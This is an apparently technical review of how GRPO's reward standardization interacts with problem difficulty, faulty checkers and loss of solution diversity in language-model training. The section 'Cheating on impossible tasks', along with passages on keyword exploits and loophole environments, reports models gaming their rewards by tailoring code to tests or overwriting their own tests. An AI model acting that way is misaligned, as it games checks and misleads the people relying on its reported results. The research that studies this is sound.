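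Reinforcement learning systems often normalize rewards to keep training stable when reward sizes vary widely, as they do between Atari games. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, point out that this reason hardly applies to mathematics, where correct answers usually score 1 and wrong ones 0. Normalizing for this reason also does not require a separate standard deviation for each group. Liu and colleagues note that the usual practice is to compute one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales every group equally and leaves the balance between problems unchanged.

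In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) base their case for dividing by each group's standard deviation on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard rule in optimization is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature. A pass rate near 0 or 1 changes little when the parameters move, and its curvature is low. In a simplified model, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature near the current parameters is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore takes longer steps on problems with low curvature, where they are safe, than on problems where they could overshoot.

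Dividing by the standard deviation gives a faster guaranteed rate of convergence than not dividing, provided the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over problems and training steps. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per problem and no interference between problems. In a real run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between curvature and reward variance was 0.41. The gradients of different problems hardly overlapped at first but overlapped more as training went on, so the assumption of no interference became less accurate.

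They also trained this model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in three ways: dividing by each group's standard deviation, by one standard deviation for the whole batch, or not at all. The three runs looked alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, training accuracy was higher with group-level division than with no division, by about 3 points on an easier set of problems and 7 points on a harder one. The gap then narrowed. Group-level division also did better than batch-level division, which suggests that the balance between problems mattered, not just the overall size of the updates.

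With a 7-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the training problems. Dividing by the group's standard deviation did best when many problems were still unsolved, though the test on separate competition problems used a single run. When the model could already solve most of the training set, three runs of each method showed no clear difference. An earlier version of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reported in its abstract that the division consistently improved stability and convergence. The 2026 version says the division helps when the problems that still give a signal differ in difficulty.

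Chu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: the division partly makes up for the way unanimous groups shrink the average update. The average standard deviation in their run was between 0.10 and 0.35, and dividing by numbers that small makes the update larger. In their own method, the division raised the average score on five benchmarks from 43.9% to 45.3%. Averaging over only the mixed groups, without the division, gave 47.8%.

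The 1.4-point gain from the division is weak evidence that dividing helps, though. It comes entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 52.5% to 60.0%, or three more correct answers out of 40. On the other four benchmarks together, the version without the division did slightly better.

The Dr. GRPO experiments also do not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Liu and colleagues removed that division and the division by answer length at the same time. The main benefit they report is shorter wrong answers, which they attribute to removing the division by length.

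### How standardizing removes the size of a reward

The division has another effect, which does not depend on difficulty. Suppose a developer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $b$. The group's average changes in the same way, and its standard deviation is multiplied by $a$, so the new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\,\mathrm{mean} + b)}{a\,\mathrm{std}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}} = A_i.$$

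Mean-centring removes the constant $b$. Only the division removes the factor $a$.

Suppose $k$ answers get a higher reward $u$ and the other $G-k$ get a lower reward $v$. These rewards are 1 and 0 scaled by $a = u - v$ and shifted by $b = v$. Standardizing removes both the scale and the shift, so answers with reward $u$ get the same advantage as the correct answers in a group with $k$ rewards of 1 and $G-k$ of 0, and answers with reward $v$ get the same advantage as the wrong ones.

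Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap $u - v$, so the advantages depend only on the number of answers with each reward. With mean-centring alone, the advantages stay proportional to the gap.

| Rewards in a group of eight | Standardized: higher, lower | Mean-centred: higher, lower |
|---|---|---|
| one 1, seven 0 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 |
| one 1, seven −1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.75, −0.25 |
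| one 0.1, seven 0 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.0875, −0.0125 |

In plain right-or-wrong training with standardized rewards, scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 makes no difference. Giving 2 points for correct answers to important problems and 1 point for correct answers to others also makes no difference, because each group is standardized separately.

Small rewards can also have large effects. If a checker gives 0.1 for a partly correct program and the other seven programs score 0, that program gets the same advantage as a fully correct one would. If all eight answers are correct and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, that answer gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The tiny constant that software adds to the denominator prevents this only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

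When a group contains three different rewards, their relative spacing still affects the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 produce the same advantages as 10, 5 and 0, but not the same as 1, 0.1 and 0. If a group contains only the middle and lowest rewards, standardizing produces the same advantages whether the middle reward is 0.5 or 0.1.

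## Rare rewards on hard and impossible problems

A lone success gets a standardized advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, or +3.87 in a group of 16, whether the model reasoned soundly, made a lucky guess or benefited from a checker error.

A rare success on a hard problem could come from sound reasoning, a mistake, a guess or a checker error. If the problem is impossible, sound reasoning cannot earn the reward, so training can only reinforce one of the other three.

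### A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of answers

Suppose a problem is impossible and the checker has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each answer. In a group of 16 answers, the chance that it rejects all of them is $0.99^{16}$, or 85.1%. The other 14.9% of groups contain at least one accepted answer, and most of these (13.8% of all groups) contain exactly one. After ten groups, there is an 80% chance that the checker has accepted at least one wrong answer.

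When only one of 16 answers is accepted, standardizing gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each rejected answer −0.26. Mean-centring alone gives +0.94 and −0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation thus multiplies the update from this group by 4.13, but only doubles the update from an evenly split group. If a developer halved the learning rate to offset that doubling, the update from a lone acceptance would still be about twice as large as without the division.

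The same error rate also matters on hard problems that do have an answer. If the true pass rate is 1% and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers that training reinforces are wrong.

The effect of these errors depends on whether they are related to what the model writes. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the checker accepts answer $y$. The average reward on the problem is

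$$R = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, a(y),$$

and mean-centred training follows the gradient of $R$. If $a(y)$ is 0.01 for every answer, then $R$ is 0.01 whatever the model writes, and the gradient is zero. Each accepted answer still pushes the model in some direction, but these pushes cancel on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them larger without giving them a common direction.

Now suppose the checker accepts answers that have some feature at a rate $a$, and all other answers at a lower rate $b$. If a share $q$ of the model's answers have the feature, then $R = b + (a-b)q$ and

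$$\nabla R = (a-b)\,\nabla q.$$

Training now steadily raises the share of answers with the feature. Suppose the checker always accepts these answers and never accepts others. In groups of 16, a share of 1% gives the same 14.9% of groups with an accepted answer, but all of those groups now push the model in the same direction. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average push about four times as large when the feature is this rare, and about twice as large once half of the answers have it. The division therefore speeds up learning an exploit most in the early stage. Mean-centring alone also favours the exploit, but more slowly.

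The error rates of real checkers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. At that rate, almost every group of 16 answers to an impossible problem would contain at least one accepted answer.

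The calculation also assumes that errors within a group are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested this on answers from Qwen2.5 models and reports a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, although some of it may arise because all eight answers are to the same problem. Clustered errors would affect fewer problems, but each of those more often. If the 1% average came from a 10% error rate on a tenth of the problems and no errors on the rest, 81% of the groups for the affected problems would contain an accepted answer, and none of the groups for the other problems would.

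### Lucky guesses

A perfect checker can also reward an answer that the model did not work out. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* splits the pass rate into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

Here $p_r$ is the chance that the model reaches the answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the chance that it gets the answer some other way when reasoning fails. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing alone produces an average of four correct answers in a group of 16.

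Guessing can work on ordinary mathematics problems too. In the MATH training set, 24% of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. On those problems, a random guess in that range is right 4.8% of the time. If a model solves such a problem by reasoning in 1% of attempts and guesses in the rest, guesses make up 82% of its correct answers. The real share is probably lower, because a model's failed attempts usually end in a specific wrong answer rather than a random number.

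*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang and colleagues) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with several versions of the advantage formula and tested it on eight benchmarks, four of which it classed as having a small set of possible answers. On those four, the average score was 38.5% for GRPO, 38.6% for Dr. GRPO and 39.5% for RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers and does not divide by the standard deviation. If the division greatly increased the harm from lucky guesses, removing it should have helped more than this.

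Their own method, SignBalance, averaged 43.1% on the same four benchmarks. It gives every correct answer the same advantage $c$, however rare correct answers are in the group, and sets the advantages of the wrong answers so that the total is zero. With $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the update is

$$g = c\,\frac{k}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

which in large groups is proportional to $\nabla p/(1-p)$. This gives a unit of improvement about 19 times as much weight at a pass rate of 95% as at 5%. SignBalance therefore does more than shrink the reward for lone guesses. It moves weight from hard problems to nearly solved ones, and this could explain the gain without any change in guessing. DAPO, a method that keeps the division but discards unanimous groups, scored almost as well as SignBalance on all eight benchmarks (36.3% against 36.6%, with GRPO at 34.2%). With a 3-billion-parameter model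 and a different set of benchmarks, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO were within 0.6 points of one another.

### Training on problems sorted by difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested the effect of hard problems on training. The researchers let each model attempt every MATH training problem eight times, then sorted the problems by whether all, some or none of the attempts succeeded. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set, using standard GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

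| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved in some attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Solved in no attempt | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on the problems with no success was the least useful option for all three models. The two Qwen models scored within about a point of their untrained versions, as expected if most groups contained only failures and gave no signal. This shows that these problems taught the models little, but doesn't show that they did damage.

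The researchers also selected problems with no success in one, two or four attempts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 42.0% with one attempt to 39.2% with two, 37.7% with four and 35.5% with eight. Requiring more failures removes more of the problems that the model solves occasionally, and these seem to be the useful ones. It also leaves fewer problems to train on, which may account for some of the decline.

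To test the effect of training on a single problem, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each difficulty level, for 30 runs in all. With their usual batch of 128 prompts, each run would produce 1,024 answers per step, so a model with a pass rate of one in 1,000 would succeed about once per step.

| Training problem | Average score | Lowest and highest run |
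|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.1 | |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 35.1 | 33.4 to 36.2 |
| Solved in some attempts | 35.5 | 33.9 to 37.6 |
| Solved in no attempt | 32.6 | 26.0 to 39.8 |

The best and worst of the 30 runs both used hard problems, but the best run may not belong in that category. The model already averaged a reward of 0.43 on that run's problem when the run began, so the eight earlier failures were probably bad luck or came from different settings. Without this run, the average for hard problems is 31.8.

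In three of the other nine runs, the average reward was 0.00 at both the start and the end, and the final scores were close to the untrained model's. In the remaining six, the reward rose from almost nothing to between 0.98 and 1.00, meaning the model satisfied the checker nearly every time. But the average benchmark score over these six runs was also 31.8, with individual runs between 26.0 and 35.5, and two ended below the untrained model. Learning to pass a hard problem therefore did not reliably improve performance on other math problems.

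Some of the rewarded answers contained no reasoning. In one run on a geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote only the correct final number, and training reinforced this. The average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy then fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on problems from the AMC, another American competition. The answers became shorter before accuracy dropped, so a developer could use length as an early warning.

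Other harmful problems rewarded answers that left out a necessary step. One asks how much a man spent on pills over 14 days, but the answer key gives the cost of a single day, $41. The model correctly multiplied that by 14 to get $574 and received a reward of 0. The wrong key makes this problem impossible, although sorting by pass rate would place it among the hard ones.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable kinds of text. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features linked to mathematical operations such as substituting and simplifying. Training on hard problems strengthened features linked to filler words such as "therefore" and "is", and weakened many features linked to reasoning. This fits the idea that the model learned to produce text that looks like reasoning,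 but the experiment did not show that these features caused the lower scores.

All these runs divided rewards by the standard deviation. Mean-centring alone would also have given the answer-only shortcut a positive advantage, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the division.

### The dispute over the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about hard problems in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They asked which tenth of a training set a developer should use if they can afford only a tenth. They ranked problems by how often the model solved them before this training, then trained it on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a middle tenth or a random tenth. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.4 percentage points, compared with 34.9 for the random tenth, 24.3 for the middle and 8.3 for the easiest.

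The paper's explanation is that hard problems produce mixed groups for longer. With Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, 29.5% of the groups from the hardest tenth of problems were mixed, against 7.8% from the easiest tenth. Across models and training sets, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in improvement. If the explanation is right, the difference should be smaller for a weaker model that has not yet mastered the easy problems. This was the case for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose by 40.3 points with the hardest tenth and by 36.5 with the easiest.

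The size of these gains calls for some caution. A rise of 39.4 points means Qwen3-14B started at 60.6% or below, which is low for a model of this size on grade-school mathematics. Part of the improvement may have come from learning the required answer format. On a harder test with 15 competition questions, training on the hardest tenth helped Qwen3-4B solve six of them within eight attempts, up from five, but a difference of one question is too small to mean much.

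In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found that hard problems added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. They trained small Qwen2.5 models either on all five of MATH's difficulty levels or only on levels 1 to 3. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised accuracy on MATH from 18.7% to 21.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It made almost no difference for the 3-billion-parameter model (47.0% and 46.9%). A random sample of the same size from all five levels did worse than the full set, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement.

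| | Sample-difficulty experiments | Pikus and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "hard" | No success in eight attempts | Lowest success rate in five or ten attempts | Levels 4 and 5 in MATH's own labels |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B and 14B, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B and 3B |
| Successes on hard problems | Rare or absent | Enough for 30% to 40% mixed groups on GSM8K (Qwen3 and Phi-4) | Regular (1.5B model: 12% to 15% on level 5) |
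| Group size | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Effect of hard problems | Little gain, sometimes harm | Largest gain | No gain, or a small loss |

Much of the disagreement between the sample-difficulty experiments and Pikus and colleagues comes from how they define "hard". In both, models learned from problems they solved occasionally and learned little from problems they almost never solved. Pikus and colleagues call the occasionally solved problems hard, while many of them would fall in the medium set of the sample-difficulty experiments.

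This does not explain the results of Yadav and colleagues, whose models did solve some of the hardest problems. Their reward may be one reason, because it also depends on whether the checker can find an answer in the response. On level 5, a correct answer scores 8, a wrong answer scores −2.3, and a response with no answer the checker can find scores −6. If a group of four contains three wrong answers and one response of this last kind, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 after standardizing. Training then reinforces the wrong answers for being in the right format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to give a readable answer to 18% of level 5 problems, so such groups were probably common.

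The larger reward for solving a level 5 problem also has less effect than it seems, because standardizing cancels out the reward's size in groups that contain only correct and wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found another benefit of focusing on problems with a low success rate. Their method increased the share of test problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, a measure that fell during ordinary GRPO training. However, the method also added a term that preserves the model's earlier behaviour, which may explain part of the increase.

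None of these studies trained on the same hard problems both with and without dividing by the standard deviation. Pikus and colleagues describe their advantages as mean-centred only, whereas the sample-difficulty experiments used standardized advantages, but the two studies also differ in their models, problems and length of training.

### Training with a faulty checker

Experiments that deliberately add errors to the checker give more direct evidence about wrong rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the effect of random errors on problems that have correct answers. Let $\rho_+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward is $\rho_+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho_-$ for a correct one, so the difference between them is

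$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

Training favours correct answers if $J$ is positive and wrong ones if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts without learning. An impossible problem has no correct answers to favour, so the checker's random errors on it cause only drift, even when the checker works well on other problems.

Accepting wrong answers nevertheless seems to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three repetitions. The model scored 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean checker, 47.8% when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong answers. $J$ is 0.9 for both of the imperfect checkers.

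Dividing by the standard deviation could contribute to this difference. If the true pass rate is $p$, the checker accepts a share $\tilde p = \rho_+ + Jp$ of the answers. In large groups, the average standardized update is

$$\frac{J\,\nabla p}{\sqrt{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}}.$$

At a true pass rate of 5%, wrongly accepting 10% of wrong answers cuts this update to 56% of its value with a clean checker, while wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers leaves it at 95%. With mean-centring alone, either error leaves it at 90%. False acceptances increase the standard deviation of the rewards, so dividing by it enlarges the update less. At a true pass rate of 95%, the two errors swap effects, so the overall effect depends on how many hard and easy problems the training set contains. *The Illusion of Diversity* did not test this explanation.

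It also matters whether errors affect single answers or whole groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models with both kinds of error on programming problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the clean run when all the scores in up to 15% of groups were reversed. Reversing just 10% of individual scores lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

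A likely reason is that independent checker errors add noise on problems that would otherwise give no signal. If all eight answers fail and the checker reverses every score, all eight get 1 and the advantages are still zero. If it instead reverses each score independently with a probability of 10%, 57% of these all-failed groups get mixed scores, and training on them reinforces wrong answers.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic tasks with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular keyword. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the keyword and how much the keyword increased its reward. When the keyword worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

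Wrong answer keys can cause a milder version of this effect. Gupta and Joshi also cover training on keys that researchers had replaced with the model's own wrong answers, which makes the problems impossible but still lets the model earn the reward. Replacing 10% of the keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. Corrections designed for random checker errors did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

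Reward during training can hide such failures. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO in environments that contained a deliberate loophole until the reward was higher than in a clean run. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with one kind of loophole performed poorly when tested without it, because it had learned the shortcut instead of the task.

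These experiments changed the checker or the training data, but not the normalization. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared GRPO with variants including Dr. GRPO, using a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. After 80 steps, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs, though Dr. GRPO was slightly ahead in both repetitions. A run this short with a model this small could easily miss an effect that builds up slowly.

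### Cheating on impossible tasks

Programming tasks give a model more ways to get a reward it does not deserve, because it may be able to tailor its code to the tests or change the tests themselves. On an impossible task, cheating is the only way to get a reward. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating with coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones.

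*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models, which developers train in many stages. Its results therefore don't separate the effect of group-relative rewards from that of other training methods, let alone isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. The results do show that capable models can find ways to pass tasks where honest work earns nothing. If one of 16 attempts at such a task passed by cheating during training, standardizing the rewards would give that attempt +3.87 and each of the 15 honest failures −0.26, including any in which the model stopped and reported the contradiction.

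Gupta and Joshi review experiments that tracked models during training in which they could overwrite their own tests. In one experiment, only two of eight models learned to do this. In another, the model's early attempts to cheat failed, and it returned to honest work for a time before trying again and succeeding. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems honestly. When the researchers reduced the advantage of answers for which the model's internal activity resembled cheating, the cheating rate fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

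## Problems the model already solves

As the pass rate on a problem rises from 50% towards 100%, failures become rarer and each one gets a larger negative advantage. In a group of eight with standardized rewards, each correct answer gets +1.00 when four are correct, +0.77 when five are, +0.58 when six are and +0.38 when seven are. Over the same range, the advantage of each wrong answer goes from −1.00 to −1.29, −1.73 and −2.65.

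The signal also fades because all-correct groups become more common, and those groups give no signal. In the table, "average push" is the sum of the absolute standardized advantages in a group, averaged over all groups and compared with its value at a pass rate of 50%.

| Pass rate | All eight correct | Exactly one failure | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 27% | 82% |
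| 0.9 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 28% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 7% | 6% |

### What the last failures teach

In a group of eight with one failure, half of the total push goes toward making that answer less likely, and the seven correct answers share the other half. Training near saturation therefore removes the errors that still turn up in the samples. An error the model makes once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of such groups, so it can persist for a long time. A correct answer reached through poor reasoning does not count as an error.

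Removing these errors can still be useful. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO only on MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 28.2% to 28.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 35.8% to 38.7% for Qwen3-4B. Some of these problems probably had pass rates below 100%, since a problem with a 95% pass rate has a 66% chance of being solved eight times out of eight. Later groups would then have contained a few failures to learn from. The gains were larger when they added deliberately wrong answers to the groups.

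A correct answer can also receive the large negative advantage. If its errors were independent, the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 would reject at least one answer in 58% of groups of eight correct answers. If the checker tends to reject an unusual notation, the model learns to avoid that notation.

### Several correct methods, one reward

A problem often has more than one correct solution, and the checker gives each a 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a model that always uses one correct method and a model that uses ten equally often both get the highest possible average reward. Training still favours the method that is already more common.

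If five of seven correct answers use method A and two use method B, each gets the same advantage, but training reinforces A five times and B twice. For a simple model in which every answer has its own parameter, Lochab and colleagues calculate the expected change in the ratio of the two probabilities after one update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\right] = \eta\, G\, A_+\,\bigl(\pi(A)-\pi(B)\bigr).$$

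Here $A_+$ is the advantage of a correct answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The more common method's lead grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. As the pass rate nears 100%, $A_+$ shrinks and this growth slows, but it never reverses.

Suppose a model uses method A in 30% of its attempts and method B in 20%, both correct, and gives the same wrong answer in the other 50%. If the updates follow the exact gradient, A's share of the correct answers rises from 60% to 69% by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, then to 83% at a pass rate of 99% and 93% at 99.9%. Much of this narrowing toward A happens after the model already solves the problem in 90% of its attempts.

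Dividing by the standard deviation changes the pace but not these shares. With mean-centring alone, going from 90% to 99% takes nearly seven times as many steps as going from 50% to 90%. With the division, it takes about two and a half times as many in large groups. A run of fixed length can therefore end with a narrower range of methods when it uses the division, although the division does not cause the narrowing.

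Chance can also affect which correct answer becomes dominant. Lochab and colleagues simulated a model with three correct answers that all started out equally likely. One eventually took over, and which one depended on chance in the early samples.

The size of the group matters because a rare method can gain directly only if it appears in a sample. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group gives a training signal but contains no example of a given rare method. If the pass rate is $p$ and the model uses the method correctly in a share $\tau$ of its attempts, the probability is

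$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 90% and with $\tau$ = 5%, this probability is 17% for groups of two, 39% for groups of eight, 19% for groups of 32 and 4% for groups of 64. The risk is highest at common group sizes such as eight, because groups of two often give no signal and groups of 64 usually include the rare method.

To reduce that risk, Plyusov and colleagues shrink the advantages in groups with many correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% with ordinary GRPO to 70.3%.

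### Does real training narrow the range of solutions?

Three features of training could narrow a language model's range of solutions: group normalization, on-policy sampling (training only on answers the current model writes), and repeated training on the same problems.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems 20 times, with eight answers per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct answers grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

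After the fifth pass, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average single-attempt accuracy barely changed between the fifth and twentieth passes (37.3% and 37.7%). The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Long training clearly did harm here, but the experiment does not separate the effect of repeating problems from the effect of making many updates. Separating them would take an equally long run on fresh problems. Group normalization did not cause this decline. The final 70.6% matches the scores Chen, Zheng and colleagues list for REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method that they ran with rewards of +1 and −1 and a moving-average baseline instead of a group average.

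In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) directly measured the range of solutions a model finds. They used Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could count how many a model still found in 320 attempts. They studied one model trained with PPO on a single answer per problem and another trained with GRPO.

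The table shows their results alongside the MATH-500 scores from the overtraining experiments. For MATH-500, "breadth" is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. For Countdown, it is the average share of a problem's solutions that the model found.

| Training | Group normalization | Single-attempt accuracy | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, MATH-500 | No | 64.5% to 75.5% | 96.2% to 92.0% |
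| GRPO, MATH-500 | Yes | 64.5% to 77.5% | 96.2% to 93.0% |
| PPO, Countdown | No | 5.1% to 28.5% | 33.7% to 11.1% |
| GRPO, Countdown | Yes | 12.1% to 42.9% | 46.7% to 26.8% |

Breadth fell with and without group normalization. The two Countdown runs used different starting models and settings, so the larger fall under PPO does not show that normalization protects breadth.

The Countdown models could still carry out the missing solutions but had mostly stopped starting them. Zhou and Li identified 28 openings, each a first number and operation, that the PPO model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model.

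The loss also affected problems the model could still solve. On 58 problems that the PPO model could solve at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. A grade-school problem about cookies is an example outside Countdown. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved it in 59 of 64 attempts, and ten of those solutions worked backwards from the final number. After reinforcement learning, none of 64 attempts worked backwards, and 53 set up the same kind of equation.

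On-policy sampling is the most likely cause in Countdown. Zhou and Li also trained a model on several program-written solutions per problem, and it found 70.9% of the solutions with a single-attempt accuracy of 33.3%. However, they deliberately showed it a variety of solutions, so the source of the answers was not the only difference. The experiments also do not rule out that repetition contributed.

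Nguyen and colleagues' GRPO runs also lost coverage, and they provide evidence that this can happen without repeating problems. Their 500 steps with batches of 64 used about 32,000 problems from a training set of about 40,000, so the model may not have seen any problem twice. The share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 256 attempts still fell from 96.0% to 92.8%. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, it fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. But on the 2024 AIME, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 81.8% to 84.8%.

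Accuracy fell mostly on problems whose correct answers had been unlikely before training. Part of the loss on Minerva came from a change of method. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at first used a mixture of code and reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems and gradually replaced code, although code had worked better on Minerva.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to on-policy sampling. They reproduced it in a simple simulation with two correct answers and no group normalization, where the initially more likely answer became even more likely and the other became less likely. When they instead trained on both answers equally, regardless of how likely the model was to produce each one, the less likely answer caught up.

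On-policy sampling is the only feature that all these declines in breadth share. Group normalization and repetition can affect how fast breadth falls, but it also fell without group normalization and probably without repetition.

### Protection without defence

The zero signal from all-correct groups helps by stopping the pressure toward whichever correct method is most common. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this indirectly with a version of REINFORCE that keeps training on all-correct groups but gives correct answers less weight. Leaving those groups out raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 73.7% to 77.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and from 77.9% to 80.2% on Minerva, but lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.0 and 6.3 points, respectively. GRPO leaves these groups out automatically, unless a length penalty or another added reward gives the correct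 answers different scores.

But a zero signal on a solved problem does not stop updates from other problems from changing the model's behaviour on it. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *MCPO* that a model's behaviour on problems it had just solved in every attempt had drifted one step later.

Such forgetting is hard to measure because a model can fail by chance on a problem it previously solved in every attempt. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with images and brought back some that it had earlier solved in all eight attempts. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the new group of attempts contained at least one failure. But a problem with a constant pass rate of 97% would also produce at least one failure in about 21% of groups. The same difficulty affects the drift reported in *MCPO*, since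 selecting problems with perfect scores includes some that got those scores by luck.

A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues gives better evidence. Starting from one saved model, they retrained on a set of solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They counted how many problems the model still solved in all 16 attempts. The delayed group lagged further behind as the delay grew, and the 20-step group recovered after its problems returned. This suggests that models get worse at solved problems when training moves on to others, and that revisiting those problems helps.

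The overtraining experiments found more severe losses on harder benchmarks. The untrained model solved 711 test problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model failed 152 of these in every attempt. Luck explains some of the failures, since the untrained model had solved 61 of the 152 only once. But it had solved 32 of them at least five times. For a problem with five successes, the chance of all five falling in the untrained model's attempts would be only 3% if the pass rate had not changed. Few of these were problems the untrained model solved almost every time, so the results are better evidence that training can erase rare abilities than that it erases reliable ones.

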